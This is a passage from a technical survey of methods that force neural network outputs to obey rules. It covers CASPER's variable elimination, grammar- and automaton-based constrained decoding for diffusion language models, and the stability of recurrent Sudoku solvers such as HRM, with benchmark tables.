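Every illegal output receives a probability of exactly zero, and the legal outputs keep their relative probabilities. Token masking failed to preserve these in the shop example, where it made "soccer gloves" more likely than "used soccer shoes". The sum is hard to calculate because it runs over every possible output. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compile the rules in advance into a *circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts. The layer can then calculate the sum in time proportional to the product of two circuit sizes, one for the rules and one for the probabilities. If the rules are tightly connected, though, their circuit can become too large to build or use.

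### CASPER's two stages

CCN+ works with yes-or-no labels, so it needs nine of them to represent a Sudoku cell. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduces a hard layer for variables with any finite number of values. The layer is meant to keep the guarantee on problems too large for the earlier layers. Before it receives any input, CASPER compiles the rules using a variable order that the user chooses. Then, for each input, it goes through the variables in that order and gives each one its highest-scoring legal value.

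Konathala and colleagues illustrate the rules with pictures of shapes that have a colour, a size and a form. All big shapes and all yellow shapes are circles. With a third rule, that small shapes are never circles, the example shows both stages. The order here is colour, size, then form.

The offline stage works backwards and eliminates one variable at a time.

1. It eliminates form. All three rules mention form, and CASPER looks for rules that could together leave no form at all. "Yellow shapes are circles" and "small shapes are never circles" do so for a small yellow shape. CASPER therefore adds a rule about the two earlier variables, that yellow shapes are not small.
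2. It eliminates size. Only the new rule still mentions size, and it always leaves "big" available, so CASPER adds nothing.
3. It reaches colour. No remaining rule restricts colour by itself, so all three colours are legal.

Now suppose the network returns these scores for a picture.

| Variable | Scores | Separate favourites | CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yellow 0.5, red 0.3, blue 0.2 | yellow | yellow |
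| Size | small 0.7, big 0.3 | small | big |
| Form | square 0.6, circle 0.3, triangle 0.1 | square | circle |

Picking the highest-scoring value for each attribute separately gives a small yellow square, which breaks the rule that yellow shapes are circles. Arc consistency doesn't prevent this, because every value in the table has a compatible partner under each rule, so it removes none of them. CASPER picks yellow, and the added rule then excludes "small" despite its score of 0.7. The rules allow a big yellow shape to be only a circle.

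Without the added rule, CASPER would have chosen yellow and small, which break none of the three original rules by themselves, and then found no legal form.

### Why CASPER never reaches a dead end

Konathala and colleagues prove that any legal choice of the earlier variables can be extended to the next one. If the earlier choices left no value for the next variable, some group of rules would have to jointly exclude every value. The offline stage looked for such groups and added a rule against the earlier choices that trigger them. The earlier choices would therefore break an added rule, so they would not be legal. Repeating the argument from the first variable to the last shows that the finished output is legal, whatever scores the network returns.

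Propagation after each choice would also have prevented the failure in the shapes example, because yellow forces a circle and a circle forces "big". It did not prevent the failure in the roster example, where assigning Dev to the morning shift left two nurses for three other shifts. CASPER's offline stage would have ruled out Dev for the morning in advance, because it keeps only those values of the first variable that belong to a full solution.

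Every partial output can therefore be extended to a complete, valid one, and CASPER needs no solver when it runs and never backtracks. This guarantee is weaker than global consistency, which would let a program fix the variables in any order. If a user compiles for the order colour, size, form but then fixes the form first, the proof no longer applies.

CASPER also adjusts the scores, because the layer has to return numbers the network can learn from. When the top-scoring value is illegal, CASPER moves the best legal value just above it, changing the scores as little as is practical. In one of the paper's examples, the shape must be yellow, but the network scores yellow at 0.3 and the other colours at 0.5 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, yellow rises to 0.405, the 0.5 falls to 0.395, and the 0.2 stays the same. CASPER uses a fast approximation of the smallest possible change, which can lower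 some scores more than necessary. It still selects the same value as the exact calculation, and later steps depend only on the selected values, so the approximation cannot affect which values are legal in those steps.

### The order of the variables can change the answer

If size comes first in the shapes example, CASPER picks "small". Yellow is then illegal, so CASPER picks red, and then square, the best form that is not a circle. This gives a small red square instead of a big yellow circle. Both are legal, but multiplying the separate scores gives 0.126 for the square and only 0.045 for the circle.

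CASPER takes the best legal value at each step and doesn't compare complete outputs. A semantic probabilistic layer starting from the same scores would compare them, giving the small red square a probability of 38%, the big yellow circle 13%, and the other five legal combinations the rest. CASPER's output is guaranteed to be legal for any order of steps, but a poor order can lead to a legal output that the network's scores make unlikely.

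### Conflict width

The order also determines how much computation compilation takes. We start with a graph that has a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a rule. Going from the last variable to the first, we add lines between all of each variable's earlier neighbours, since eliminating the variable may create a rule that involves them all. The *conflict width* is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable has in the finished graph. It is 2 for the order colour, size, form, because form shares rules with both earlier variables, and 1 for the order colour, form, size.

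For $r$ rules, $n$ variables, at most $k$ values per variable and conflict width $w$, compilation takes time of the order of

$$(r+n)\,k^{w+1}.$$

The exponent comes from the added rules. If a variable has $w$ earlier neighbours, their values can form up to $k^w$ combinations, and the program may have to compare each combination with all $k$ values of the variable itself. With nine values per variable, the factor is 81 at width 1 and about 387 million at width 8.

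*Adaptive consistency*, an older algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, also eliminates variables one by one and has the same worst case. No reformulation can be fast on every problem unless P equals NP, because compiling the rules also determines whether they have any solution. CASPER adds a way to attach the compiled rules to a network, use them quickly on graphics processors and train the network through them.

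### Valid routes, mostly not the best ones

The main test was the Warcraft task, in which a network receives a map and must find the route with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right. Konathala and colleagues used 1,000 test maps of each size and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Optimal, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
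| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER added only at use | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER in training, then removed | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

On the large maps, every route was valid, but only about one in eight had the lowest possible cost. Including those, 40.5% of routes cost at most 10% more than the best one.

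Better search would probably not have helped much. In a related experiment on the large maps, Konathala and colleagues searched the network's probabilities exactly, considering only routes that move down or right, and found an optimal route on 6.3% of the maps. They conclude that the network roughly locates the best route but ranks nearby alternatives badly.

Adding CASPER to a trained network worked almost as well as training with it. When the layer was removed after training, however, the share of valid routes on small maps fell to 60.5%, slightly below that of the plain network, so the network had not learned to connect its routes without the layer. The guarantee therefore covers only what the layer emits, and a system that lets a network revise that output has to apply the layer again.

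The result also depends on how Konathala and colleagues wrote the rules. If the rules describe which neighbouring squares belong to a route, the conflict width grows with the side of the map, and compilation becomes impractical. They therefore used one variable for each step of a walk, with the square occupied at that step as its value. Each square must be next to the previous one until the walk reaches the goal, where it stays. The variables form a chain with a conflict width of 1, whatever the size of the map.

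A walk may visit the same square twice, so a separate program removes any loops afterwards. This is harmless because the remaining route is still connected. Forbidding repeated squares directly would have linked every step to every other, so the steps would no longer have formed a chain.

Even then, compiling the rules for a 30×30 map took 32.1 hours when any square could appear at any step. The time fell to about 16 minutes after Konathala and colleagues removed, for each step, the squares that a walk could not have reached by then or from which it could not reach the goal in time. Specifying the rules for this test took considerable ingenuity, although the CASPER algorithm needs no other problem-specific engineering, as they write.

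### Speed, and where rivals were more accurate

The other benchmark used images of handwritten digits. In the first version, a network reads up to 1,024 digits and predicts their total, and the rule requires the digits to add up to that total. In the second, the network adds two long numbers. The competing methods included CTSketch, A-NeSI and DeepSoftLog, which use the rules in training but cannot guarantee legal outputs in general. The table shows the seconds needed for one pass through the training data. A method timed out if it needed more than five seconds per training example.

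| Method | Maps, 12×12 | Maps, 30×30 | 2 digits | 16 digits | 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 11.8 | 80.8 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 240.3 |
| CTSketch | 2.0 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 239.2 |
| A-NeSI | not tested | not tested | 11.8 | 24.7 | 995.8 |
| DeepSoftLog | 616.2 | 1,072.5 | 33.3 | 386.6 | timed out |
| CCN+ | 202.8 | timed out | 26.9 | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | 4.1 | timed out | timed out |

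CASPER was much faster than the other hard layers on every task they completed. CTSketch was faster still, particularly on the maps, but only 6.1% of its routes on the large maps were valid.

The semantic probabilistic layer's time-out on 12×12 maps is surprising, because Ahmed and colleagues had already used one on maps of that size. Konathala and colleagues had it compile their step-by-step version of the task, which may not suit its circuits. In the earlier experiment, the layer returned exactly the reference route on 78.2% of maps, compared with 73.9% for CASPER in the later one. The set-ups differ too much to show which layer is better, but the earlier result shows that the semantic probabilistic layer can handle 12×12 maps when the task is in a suitable form.

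Several rivals were more accurate than CASPER on the shortest sums, which add two digits. CCN+ was right in 97.4% of cases and CASPER in 95.9%. DeepSoftLog (77.8%) and A-NeSI (76.9%) also beat CASPER (73.7%) at adding two 15-digit numbers, and DeepSoftLog did better at adding two 100-digit numbers, with 28.0% against CASPER's 13.8%. DeepSoftLog has a hand-designed method for carrying digits, which doesn't transfer to totalling many single digits.

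On long sums, outputs can obey the rule and still be mostly wrong. Without the layer, the digits and the total agreed in 0.7% of sums of 256 digits. Adding CASPER at inference raised this to 100%, but only 7.8% of the totals were correct. The network read 98.7% of individual digits correctly, which means about three errors per sum.

A simpler method also guarantees this rule. CTSketch and DeepSoftLog calculate the total from the digits they have read, so the total always matches those digits. A hard layer is more useful when the rules allow several answers and no formula gives the output directly.

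### Sudoku and the 27 separate groups

The Sudoku test used 500 boards with handwritten digits. One network reads the digits, and a second fills in the board. CASPER then corrects the second network's scores, a third network blanks out cells that look unreliable, and a conventional solver completes the rest. Immediately after CASPER, 66.0% of the boards were entirely correct, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch and 18.9% for A-NeSI. After the solver ran, the differences were smaller, with 84.7% correct for CASPER, 81.0% for CTSketch and 70.0% for A-NeSI.

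CASPER does not guarantee a legal board here. According to the paper's appendix, compiling the rules for the whole board is intractable. Each cell shares a rule with 20 others, so whichever cell comes last in the order has 20 earlier neighbours. The conflict width is therefore at least 20, and the factor $k^{w+1}$ is at least $9^{21}$, or about $10^{20}$.

Konathala and colleagues instead apply CASPER separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, so that each compilation involves only nine cells. The proof then covers each group only in isolation, but the groups overlap. Suppose a row contains two 4s, and CASPER changes one to a 7. If the column through that cell already contains a 7, the change breaks the column, and repairing the column may break the row again. The paper describes no step that reconciles the groups, and it reports how many boards were correct but not how many were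 legal.

The paper also doesn't test the same board-filling network without CASPER. The CASPER version kept that network fixed, while CTSketch and A-NeSI retrained it, so the gap between 66.0% and 25.2% may not come from the layer alone. The system could easily be extended to check all 27 groups at the end and withhold any board that fails.

### Contradictory rules and wrong rules

CASPER's proof assumes that the rules have at least one solution. If they have none, the offline stage reports this before the system handles any input. In the problem with three shifts and two nurses, where AC-3 found nothing wrong, eliminating the night shift creates a new rule that the same nurse must work both the morning and the evening, since otherwise nobody is free for the night. This contradicts the rule that those shifts need different nurses, so the next eliminations leave no legal value and CASPER flags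 the rules as unsatisfiable.

In a semantic probabilistic layer, contradictory rules make every $c(x,y)$ zero. The sum in the formula is then also zero, so the layer has no probabilities to return.

The offline check can find contradictions only among rules that CASPER compiles together. If a designer splits the rules into groups, as in the Sudoku test, each group may have solutions even though the whole set has none. The check also cannot detect a wrong rule that is consistent with the others. Konathala and colleagues warn that CASPER enforces mistaken rules as reliably as correct ones, and that users may overlook errors because every output appears valid.

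## Diffusion language models: checking unfinished text at every step

CASPER can keep every partial output extendable because it fixes the variables in an order that the user chose in advance. A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and fills them in no preset order, going wherever its predictions are most confident, so a closing bracket may appear before anything inside the brackets. Every step leaves a provisional output with gaps, and the useful guarantee is that some legal text can still fill them.

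### Why these models break rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started each experiment in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* with a row of 256 blanks. At each step, the model reads the whole row, gives a probability for each possible token in every blank, and fills a few of the blanks. The standard version never changes a token after placing it, so it can't get out of a dead end without another program's help.

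Filling several blanks per step makes these models fast, but it also causes many of their errors, because the model chooses each token independently of the others it fills in at that step. Zhang and colleagues tested Dream, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on extracting information from text and writing it as JSON. 97.4% of its outputs were valid when it filled one blank per step, but only 21.0% were valid when it filled eight. On C++ tasks, 23.8% of its programs contained syntax errors when it filled two blanks per step.

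Token masking solves this problem for left-to-right models but not for diffusion models. An ordinary parser can check a token only when every token before it is filled in, so it cannot check a closing bracket that comes after three blanks.

### A grammar check that ignores the size of the gaps

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, August 2025) introduced the first method for constraining diffusion models to context-free grammars. The method checks each proposed token as follows.

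1. The model proposes a token for one of the blanks.
2. A program describes the set of all texts that contain the tokens placed so far, in the right order, with anything at all in the gaps.
3. The program tests whether any text in that set obeys the grammar.
4. If there is one, the model keeps the token. Otherwise it has to propose something else.

For example, the partial C++ program `int _ () { _ 2; }` passes because `int main() { return 2; }` fits it. The check always gives an answer because the texts that fit the gaps and obey the grammar form a context-free language, and a program can determine whether such a language is empty. Mündler and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions about how a language divides text into words and symbols, that the check never rejects a token that could lead to a legal text. Once no gaps remain, the check amounts to parsing the finished text, so it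 passes only legal outputs.

The weakness of this check is that it allows "anything at all" to fill a gap, including text too long to fit. Suppose a model writing a C program has produced `for (` followed by two blanks, and it proposes a closing bracket for the second, which leaves `for ( _ )`. In C, the brackets after `for` must contain two semicolons, which normally take two tokens. Only one blank is left, so the model can no longer complete the program legally. The check still accepts the bracket, because a gap of unlimited length could be filled to give `for (int i = 0; i < 9; i++)`. Zhang and colleagues, who give this example, explain that the method ignores the true size of the gaps to keep the computation manageable.

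Like arc consistency, this relaxed check never rejects anything that belongs to a solution, but it can accept dead ends.

After 100 rejected proposals, Mündler and colleagues' program stops using the model and fills in the rest itself, with a legal completion derived from its last successful check. This forced completion can be longer than the gap, so it would also work for the `for` loop. In their C++ tests, four models filled eight blanks per step. Without the check, between 11% and 41% of the programs were valid, depending on the model. The check alone raised that range to between 19% and 59%, and adding forced completions raised the share to more than 99% for every model. But a forced completion is an arbitrary legal string, and the model may assign it a very low probability.

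### LAVE: ten guesses and a parser

LAVE, Zhang and colleagues' own method from February 2026, uses the probabilities the model has already returned for every blank, including those it isn't about to fill.

1. The model proposes a token.
2. LAVE fills all the blanks before the last placed token with guesses drawn from the model's probabilities. It does this ten times, which gives ten beginnings of a text without gaps.
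3. A parser tests whether each beginning can continue to a legal text.
4. LAVE accepts the token if at least one beginning passes, and otherwise asks for another proposal.

In the C example, every guess puts exactly one token between the brackets. None produces a legal `for` statement, so LAVE rejects the closing bracket.

LAVE makes the opposite error from the earlier check. It can reject a good token if all ten guesses happen to fail, but each token it accepts comes with a concrete example of how to fill the gaps. To measure how often good tokens are rejected, Zhang and colleagues took correct C++ programs, cut them off at a random point and blanked out about a fifth of the remaining tokens. Ten guesses were enough to recognise 98.1% of these texts as extendable with Dream, and 97.3% with LLaDA, another open model. They acknowledge that these results come from particular models and tasks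 and that harder grammars may need more guesses.

The test was also fairly easy, since four fifths of a correct program was already in place. In *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) later ran their own version of LAVE on 2,495 tasks in which a model must call a software function with the right arguments. With LLaDA2.2, which works through a text in blocks of 32 blanks, LAVE completed 99.4% of the tasks and produced 222 tokens per second, compared with 752 for the model without constraints. With DiffusionGemma, whose blocks have 256 blanks, it completed 91.1% and produced 6 tokens per second, compared with 165 without constraints. The larger blocks may explain much of the gap between the two models, since they can leave more blanks to guess at once, but the models also differ in other ways.

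Repeated rejections can also stall generation. After five in a row, LAVE fills all the blanks up to the last placed token with the most recent set of guesses that passed the parser. If there are no such blanks, it adds one token that the parser allows. On C++, this recovery step raised the share of valid programs from 86.6% to 90.9% for LLaDA and from 92.7% to 96.0% for Dream, compared with a version that simply stopped checking after five rejections.

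The table shows the share of Dream's outputs that were valid with one attempt at each task. In the "Left to right" version, the model must write in order, with ordinary token masking.

| Task | No check | Left to right | Mündler and colleagues | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 86.8% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| C++ | 76.2% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Java | 69.5% | 84.8% | not tested | 90.9% |
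| Go | 64.6% | 78.4% | not tested | 89.3% |
| Chemical formulas | 74.0% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

With three other models, LAVE's results ranged from 89.6% to 99.7%. The method of Mündler and colleagues scored lower than they had reported, probably because these runs left out the forced completions. In one example, their method stalled with one blank left when the grammar required several more tokens.

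Forcing the model to write from left to right can backfire. It lowered LLaDA's share of valid C++ programs from 74.2% to 66.3%. In one example, Dream repeated the same `if` statement until it ran out of room.

### What LAVE leaves out of "extendable"

LAVE still produced some invalid outputs, although it is meant to accept only texts that can be extended into valid ones. Zhang and colleagues examined all of these outputs and found that every one had used up its 256 tokens. Often the model had filled the space with repeated material such as blank lines. Some Java programs, which tend to be long, needed more tokens.

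Zhang and colleagues call a text extendable if it can be completed into a legal text of any length, as is usual for left-to-right models. LAVE therefore counts the blanks between the placed tokens but not those after the last one, so it keeps the relaxation of Mündler and colleagues only at the end of the text.

The semantic parsing decoder in the section on GenCP avoided such failures by always keeping a complete ending that fitted the remaining space, whereas LAVE's stored guesses contain only the beginning of an output.

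### Drawing all the tokens together

Both grammar methods reject illegal combinations after the model has chosen each token separately. Suppose a text has two positions and only "ab" and "ba" are legal. If the model gives each letter a probability of one half in each position and draws the two separately, it produces "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" equally often, so half its outputs are illegal. Masking individual letters doesn't help because both letters are legal in both positions, so the program has to draw the pair as a whole.

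*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, July 2026) shows how to do this exactly for rules that a *finite automaton* can check. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a text from left to right, one token at a time. It accepts the text if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. An automaton that accepts only "ab" and "ba" needs five states: a starting state, one for "has read a", one for "has read b", an accepting state, and one for texts that have already broken the rule.

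Let $p_i(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ at position $i$, and let $\delta(s,v)$ be the state that the automaton reaches from state $s$ by reading $v$. Define $\beta_i(s)$ as the probability that separate draws for all the positions after $i$ would lead from state $s$ to an accepted text. At the last position, $\beta$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. A program then works backwards with

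$$\beta_{i-1}(s) = \sum_v p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v)).$$

Next it goes forwards and draws each token with probability

$$\frac{p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v))}{\beta_{i-1}(s)}.$$

In the two-letter example, the first letter is "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a", $\beta$ is 1 for the state that "b" leads to and 0 for the state that "a" leads to, so the program must draw "b".

Masking in left-to-right models leaves out this correction, which is why it made "soccer gloves" too likely. In those models, the chance of reaching a legal ending is hard to calculate because each later token depends on the earlier ones. Within a single step of a diffusion model, the predictions for different positions don't depend on each other, so the calculation is exact and fast.

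It also avoids a distortion that LAVE and similar checks introduce. Cao and colleagues give the example of a grammar that allows only "aa" and "bb", with a model that assigns "a" a probability of 0.9 in both positions. Drawing both letters jointly gives "aa" 98.8% of the time, because "aa" has a probability of 0.81 out of a legal total of 0.82. Drawing the first letter, checking that some legal ending exists and then moving on also produces only legal outputs, but it gives "aa" 90% of the time.

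After each draw, the model keeps some of the tokens and turns the rest back into blanks. The kept tokens can still be extended to a legal text of exactly the right length, because the discarded tokens were one way to do so. The maximum length therefore can't cause the failures it caused for LAVE, as long as the automaton covers all the remaining blanks. An earlier method, *DINGO* (2025), finds the most probable legal string for a block instead of drawing one at random. It guarantees that each block can be the beginning of a legal string, but the text may still be incomplete when it reaches the maximum length.

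Exact draws in every step still don't guarantee the right proportions at the end. Suppose "ab" and "ba" are again the only legal texts, and the model starts with even odds and fills the first position first. After "a", it gives "b" a probability of 0.9, but after "b", it gives "a" a probability of only 0.1. Without the constraint, the model would write "ab" nine times as often as "ba". The step-by-step method draws the first letter at even odds, and only one second letter is then legal, so it writes both texts equally often. Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, prove that such a skew arises in general, and correct it by developing several partial texts side by side and adjusting their weights after each step. The skew changes only how often each legal text appears, so the output still obeys the rules.

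### Results, and rules that do not fit an automaton

Dang and Ermon tested their method on Dream and LLaDA. The table shows Dream's results when it chose the most probable tokens. With the automaton, every output obeyed the encoded rules.

| Task | Legal, no constraint | Correct, no constraint | Correct, with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls in Python | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
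| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Countdown (reach a target with three numbers) | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

The automaton helped more when the model drew tokens at random. Random sampling lowered accuracy on JSON function calls from 63.9% to 22.3% without the automaton, but only from 71.5% to 69.0% with it. In a test on 200 function calls, the basic version of the method more than doubled the running time, but a version that repeatedly splits the text in half and processes the halves in parallel added only 4%.

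In the Sudoku test, 7.6% of the boards were wrong, although all of them obeyed the encoded rules. Dang and Ermon's automaton enforces the board's format and the starting digits, but not the rules for rows, columns and blocks. To check that digits differ, an automaton must track which digits have already appeared, which can require $2^n$ states for $n$ cells.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, avoid this by linking positions directly instead of passing information along the text. For example, if a list of ten multiple-choice answers, with four options each, must appear twice in the same order, an automaton needs a state for every possible first list, which is $4^{10}$, or about a million. Su and Zhang need only ten small rules, each requiring two positions to be equal. Their decoder, FactorDLM, eliminates variables one by one, as CASPER does, and the computation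 it needs also depends on how many variables become linked. On 900 Sudoku puzzles, it enforced all the rules and solved every puzzle. The models' predictions made no difference to this result, because the given digits allowed only one solution, which the decoder would have found even with random scores. When only the format and the given digits were enforced, the same models solved between 27% and 34% of the puzzles. They solved far more in Dang and Ermon's set-up, so these results depend heavily on details of the experiment.

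FactorDLM rejects a problem before trying to solve it if the computation would be too large. It rejected 110 of 1,483 boards for the *n*-queens puzzle, in which no two chess queens may attack each other.

Automata also have difficulty with nested structures, because the number of states grows with the depth of nesting. Records whose fields may come in any order are difficult too, because the automaton has to track which fields are already written. Earlier exact methods therefore required a fixed order. The decoder of Cao and colleagues tracks the nesting and the written fields while it runs, so it can allow any order and still draw tokens jointly. The table gives its results on the 2,495 function-calling tasks.

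| Method | DiffusionGemma, legal | DiffusionGemma, correct | LLaDA2.2, legal | LLaDA2.2, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.3% | 76.6% | 95.0% | 80.7% |
| LAVE, any order | 96.5% | 79.2% | 97.0% | 79.2% |
| DConstrain, any order | 100% | 81.6% | 100% | 81.6% |
| DConstrain, fixed order | 100% | 37.3% | 100% | 72.7% |

With a fixed order, every call DiffusionGemma made was legal, but it got fewer than half as many right as it did without any constraint. The fixed order was stricter than the task required and excluded correct answers that the model was more likely to produce. DConstrain also doesn't support every kind of rule. It could prepare only 81% to 83% of a more varied collection of JSON formats within three minutes, mostly because the rest used unsupported features.

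### Legal outputs that do not work

A program can have valid syntax and still do the wrong thing. LAVE raised the share of Dream's C++ programs with valid syntax from 76.2% to 96.0%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 25.6% to 33.5%. In the chemical formula task, nearly all of LAVE's outputs were valid, but none of the four models ever described the right molecule.

The difference between valid and working programs is clearest with forced completions. Mündler and colleagues tested them on DreamCoder, a version of Dream specialised in programming. The share of valid C++ programs rose from 19.0% to 99.2%, while the share that worked rose from 4.9% to 5.2%.

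How much a check helps depends on why the model fails. In Dang and Ermon's tests, Dream often chose the right function but wrote the call incorrectly in Python, so enforcing the format tripled its accuracy. Without the automaton, more than a quarter of its database queries broke the rules, but making them all legal raised the share that returned the right data by only 0.3 percentage points.

Errors from filling many blanks at once can be partly repaired. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tokens per step for Dream on the JSON task.

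| Tokens per step | Valid, no check | Valid, LAVE | Correct, no check | Correct, LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.8% | 76.3% | 1.1% | 20.4% |
| 8 | 21.0% | 91.7% | 7.4% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 63.6% | 97.2% | 40.4% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 99.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 100% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

At eight tokens per step, LAVE more than quadrupled the share of correct outputs, but that share was still well below what the model achieved without LAVE at one token per step, the slowest setting. At one token per step, LAVE made the few remaining invalid outputs valid but did not increase the number of correct outputs.

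Results on plans and calculations depend even more on what the rules include. Dang and Ermon's automaton solved every Countdown puzzle because it required each calculation to be right and the last one to reach the target. In Su and Zhang's version of the puzzle, the rules covered only the form of the expression and the use of distinct numbers. Every output was legal, but the models' most probable legal expressions reached the target in only 0.8% to 1.4% of cases. Random guessing would have succeeded in 1.0% of cases, and using the best fixed pattern for every puzzle would have succeeded in 13.2%.

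## Recurrent solvers and feedback loops: does a rule stay satisfied?

Recurrent solvers produce a complete answer in every round and may rewrite any part of it in the next, whereas a standard diffusion language model never changes a token once it has placed it. Recurrent solvers can therefore correct their mistakes, but they can also break a rule that the previous round's answer satisfied.

### How a legal grid becomes illegal

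Propagation only deletes values, so if every combination left in the domains satisfies a constraint, every combination left after further deletions does too. A network's next answer can contain values that its last answer did not, so it may violate a rule that the last answer satisfied.

If a 3×3 grid must contain 1, 2 and 3 in every row and column, a 1 in the top left corner and a 2 in the centre leave exactly one solution.

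| | Round t | Round t+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 |
| Middle row | 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 |
| Bottom row | 2 1 3 | 2 1 1 |

In round t, the grid satisfies all six rules. The network then changes the bottom right corner from 3 to 1, so the bottom row and the right-hand column each contain two 1s. The check in round t was correct, but it applied only to that round's grid.

A designer can respond in four ways.

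| Remedy | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck every output | Nobody uses an illegal grid in any round | The network may abandon a legal grid |
| Freeze accepted cells | Accepted cells cannot start to conflict | One wrong cell can rule out every solution |
| Rebuild the domains from the original puzzle each round | Deletions based on abandoned guesses disappear | The next answer may still break a rule |
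| Check only at the exit | The final answer is legal | Earlier outputs go unchecked, and a legal one may be lost |

Freezing is the riskiest of these. Suppose the network has filled in only the bottom right corner, with a 1. Neither given digit is in that row or column, so the grid breaks no rule, and the system freezes the 1. But the middle row has to be 3, 2, 1, because its first cell can be neither 1 (already in that column) nor 2 (already in that row). This puts a second 1 in the right-hand column, so the network can't reach a valid solution while the corner stays frozen. Freezing is safe only if the system first establishes that the frozen cells belong to a full solution, which in general takes a complete solver.

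The same corner shows why the program needs to rebuild the domains. While the corner holds a 1, propagation deletes 1 from the domain of the cell above it, where the solution needs a 1. If the network later corrects the corner to 3 but the program keeps the reduced domain, 1 is still unavailable for the cell above. Deletions based only on the given digits remain valid in every round, but those based on the network's digits are valid only as long as those digits stay.

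For a puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, the simplest safe design is to check the grid after every round and keep the first complete one that passes. A system that checks only the final round's grid would miss the solution in round t, find two 1s in round t+1 and report failure.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is a recurrent network with 27 million parameters. It updates its internal state, a large array of numbers, up to 16 times. After each update, an output layer converts the state into a complete grid. HRM learned from 1,000 very hard Sudokus in the Sudoku-Extreme collection and altered copies of them, and it solves 55.0% of the collection's test puzzles.

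In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined how HRM's answers change from one update to the next. On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept the correct answer once it had found it. On very easy puzzles, made by erasing one row or one cell from a completed grid, it remained stable only about 75% of the time. In one case, HRM had the correct grid after each of the first two updates, then replaced it with a wrong one. In rarer cases, it never solved a puzzle with a single empty cell. It can also overwrite the printed digits, because nothing in its architecture prevents this.

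Ren and Liu attribute this to the training. HRM was trained only on very hard puzzles, with a method that pushed each update to solve the whole puzzle at once, so it had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added a copy of every training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose to 59.9%. That is good evidence about the puzzles they tried, but it doesn't guarantee that HRM will keep a correct answer on other inputs.

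HRM also has the opposite problem, settling on a wrong grid and staying there. On many hard puzzles its state hovered near a wrong answer for several updates and then suddenly jumped to the right one. On others it never left. To study these wrong answers, Ren and Liu counted the rule violations in a grid $\hat y$:

$$E(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d,u) - 1\bigr).$$

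Here $u$ runs over the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and $\mathrm{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. The sum is zero exactly when the grid is legal. In the plotted case, the wrong answer was a shallow local minimum, so moving towards the correct one first increased the number of violations slightly.

HRM has no component that calculates this sum, but an ordinary program could do so after every update. Checking the sum and comparing the grid with the printed digits would expose every wrong grid. Ren and Liu instead ran HRM on versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, using ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. They then took the most common answer among the runs that had stopped by themselves. Combined with the easier training puzzles, this voting raised accuracy to 96.9%.

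Checking whether each run's answer solves the puzzle would do at least as well as the vote. Each of these Sudokus has only one solution, so an answer that passes the check is correct even if every other run gives a different one. The check would also identify the puzzles that no run had solved.

### Networks that settle

Several later designs try to make the network's state settle. Write $z$ for the state, $x$ for the puzzle and $F$ for one update. A *fixed point* is a state $z^*$ that the update leaves unchanged:

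$$z^* = F(z^*; x).$$

Once the network reaches a fixed point, its grid stops changing, whether or not the grid obeys the rules.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, introduced FPRM, which stops once its state has almost stopped changing. They prove that the state converges if every update brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor. Trained networks don't always meet this condition, and on some inputs the state circles around without settling. FPRM then takes smaller steps,

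$$z \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,z + \eta\,F(z;x),$$

and reduces $\eta$ whenever progress stalls. The smaller steps leave the fixed points where they were. Under a further condition on how $F$ behaves near a fixed point, they also make nearby states converge to it. FPRM solved 94.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles.

In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (October 2026), Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues describe SFPRM, which represents each cell by a vector of length 1, so the state can't grow without limit. They prove that a fixed point always exists, and that every starting state leads to the same fixed point if each update pulls the state strongly enough towards the puzzle. SFPRM's accuracy was 96.6%.

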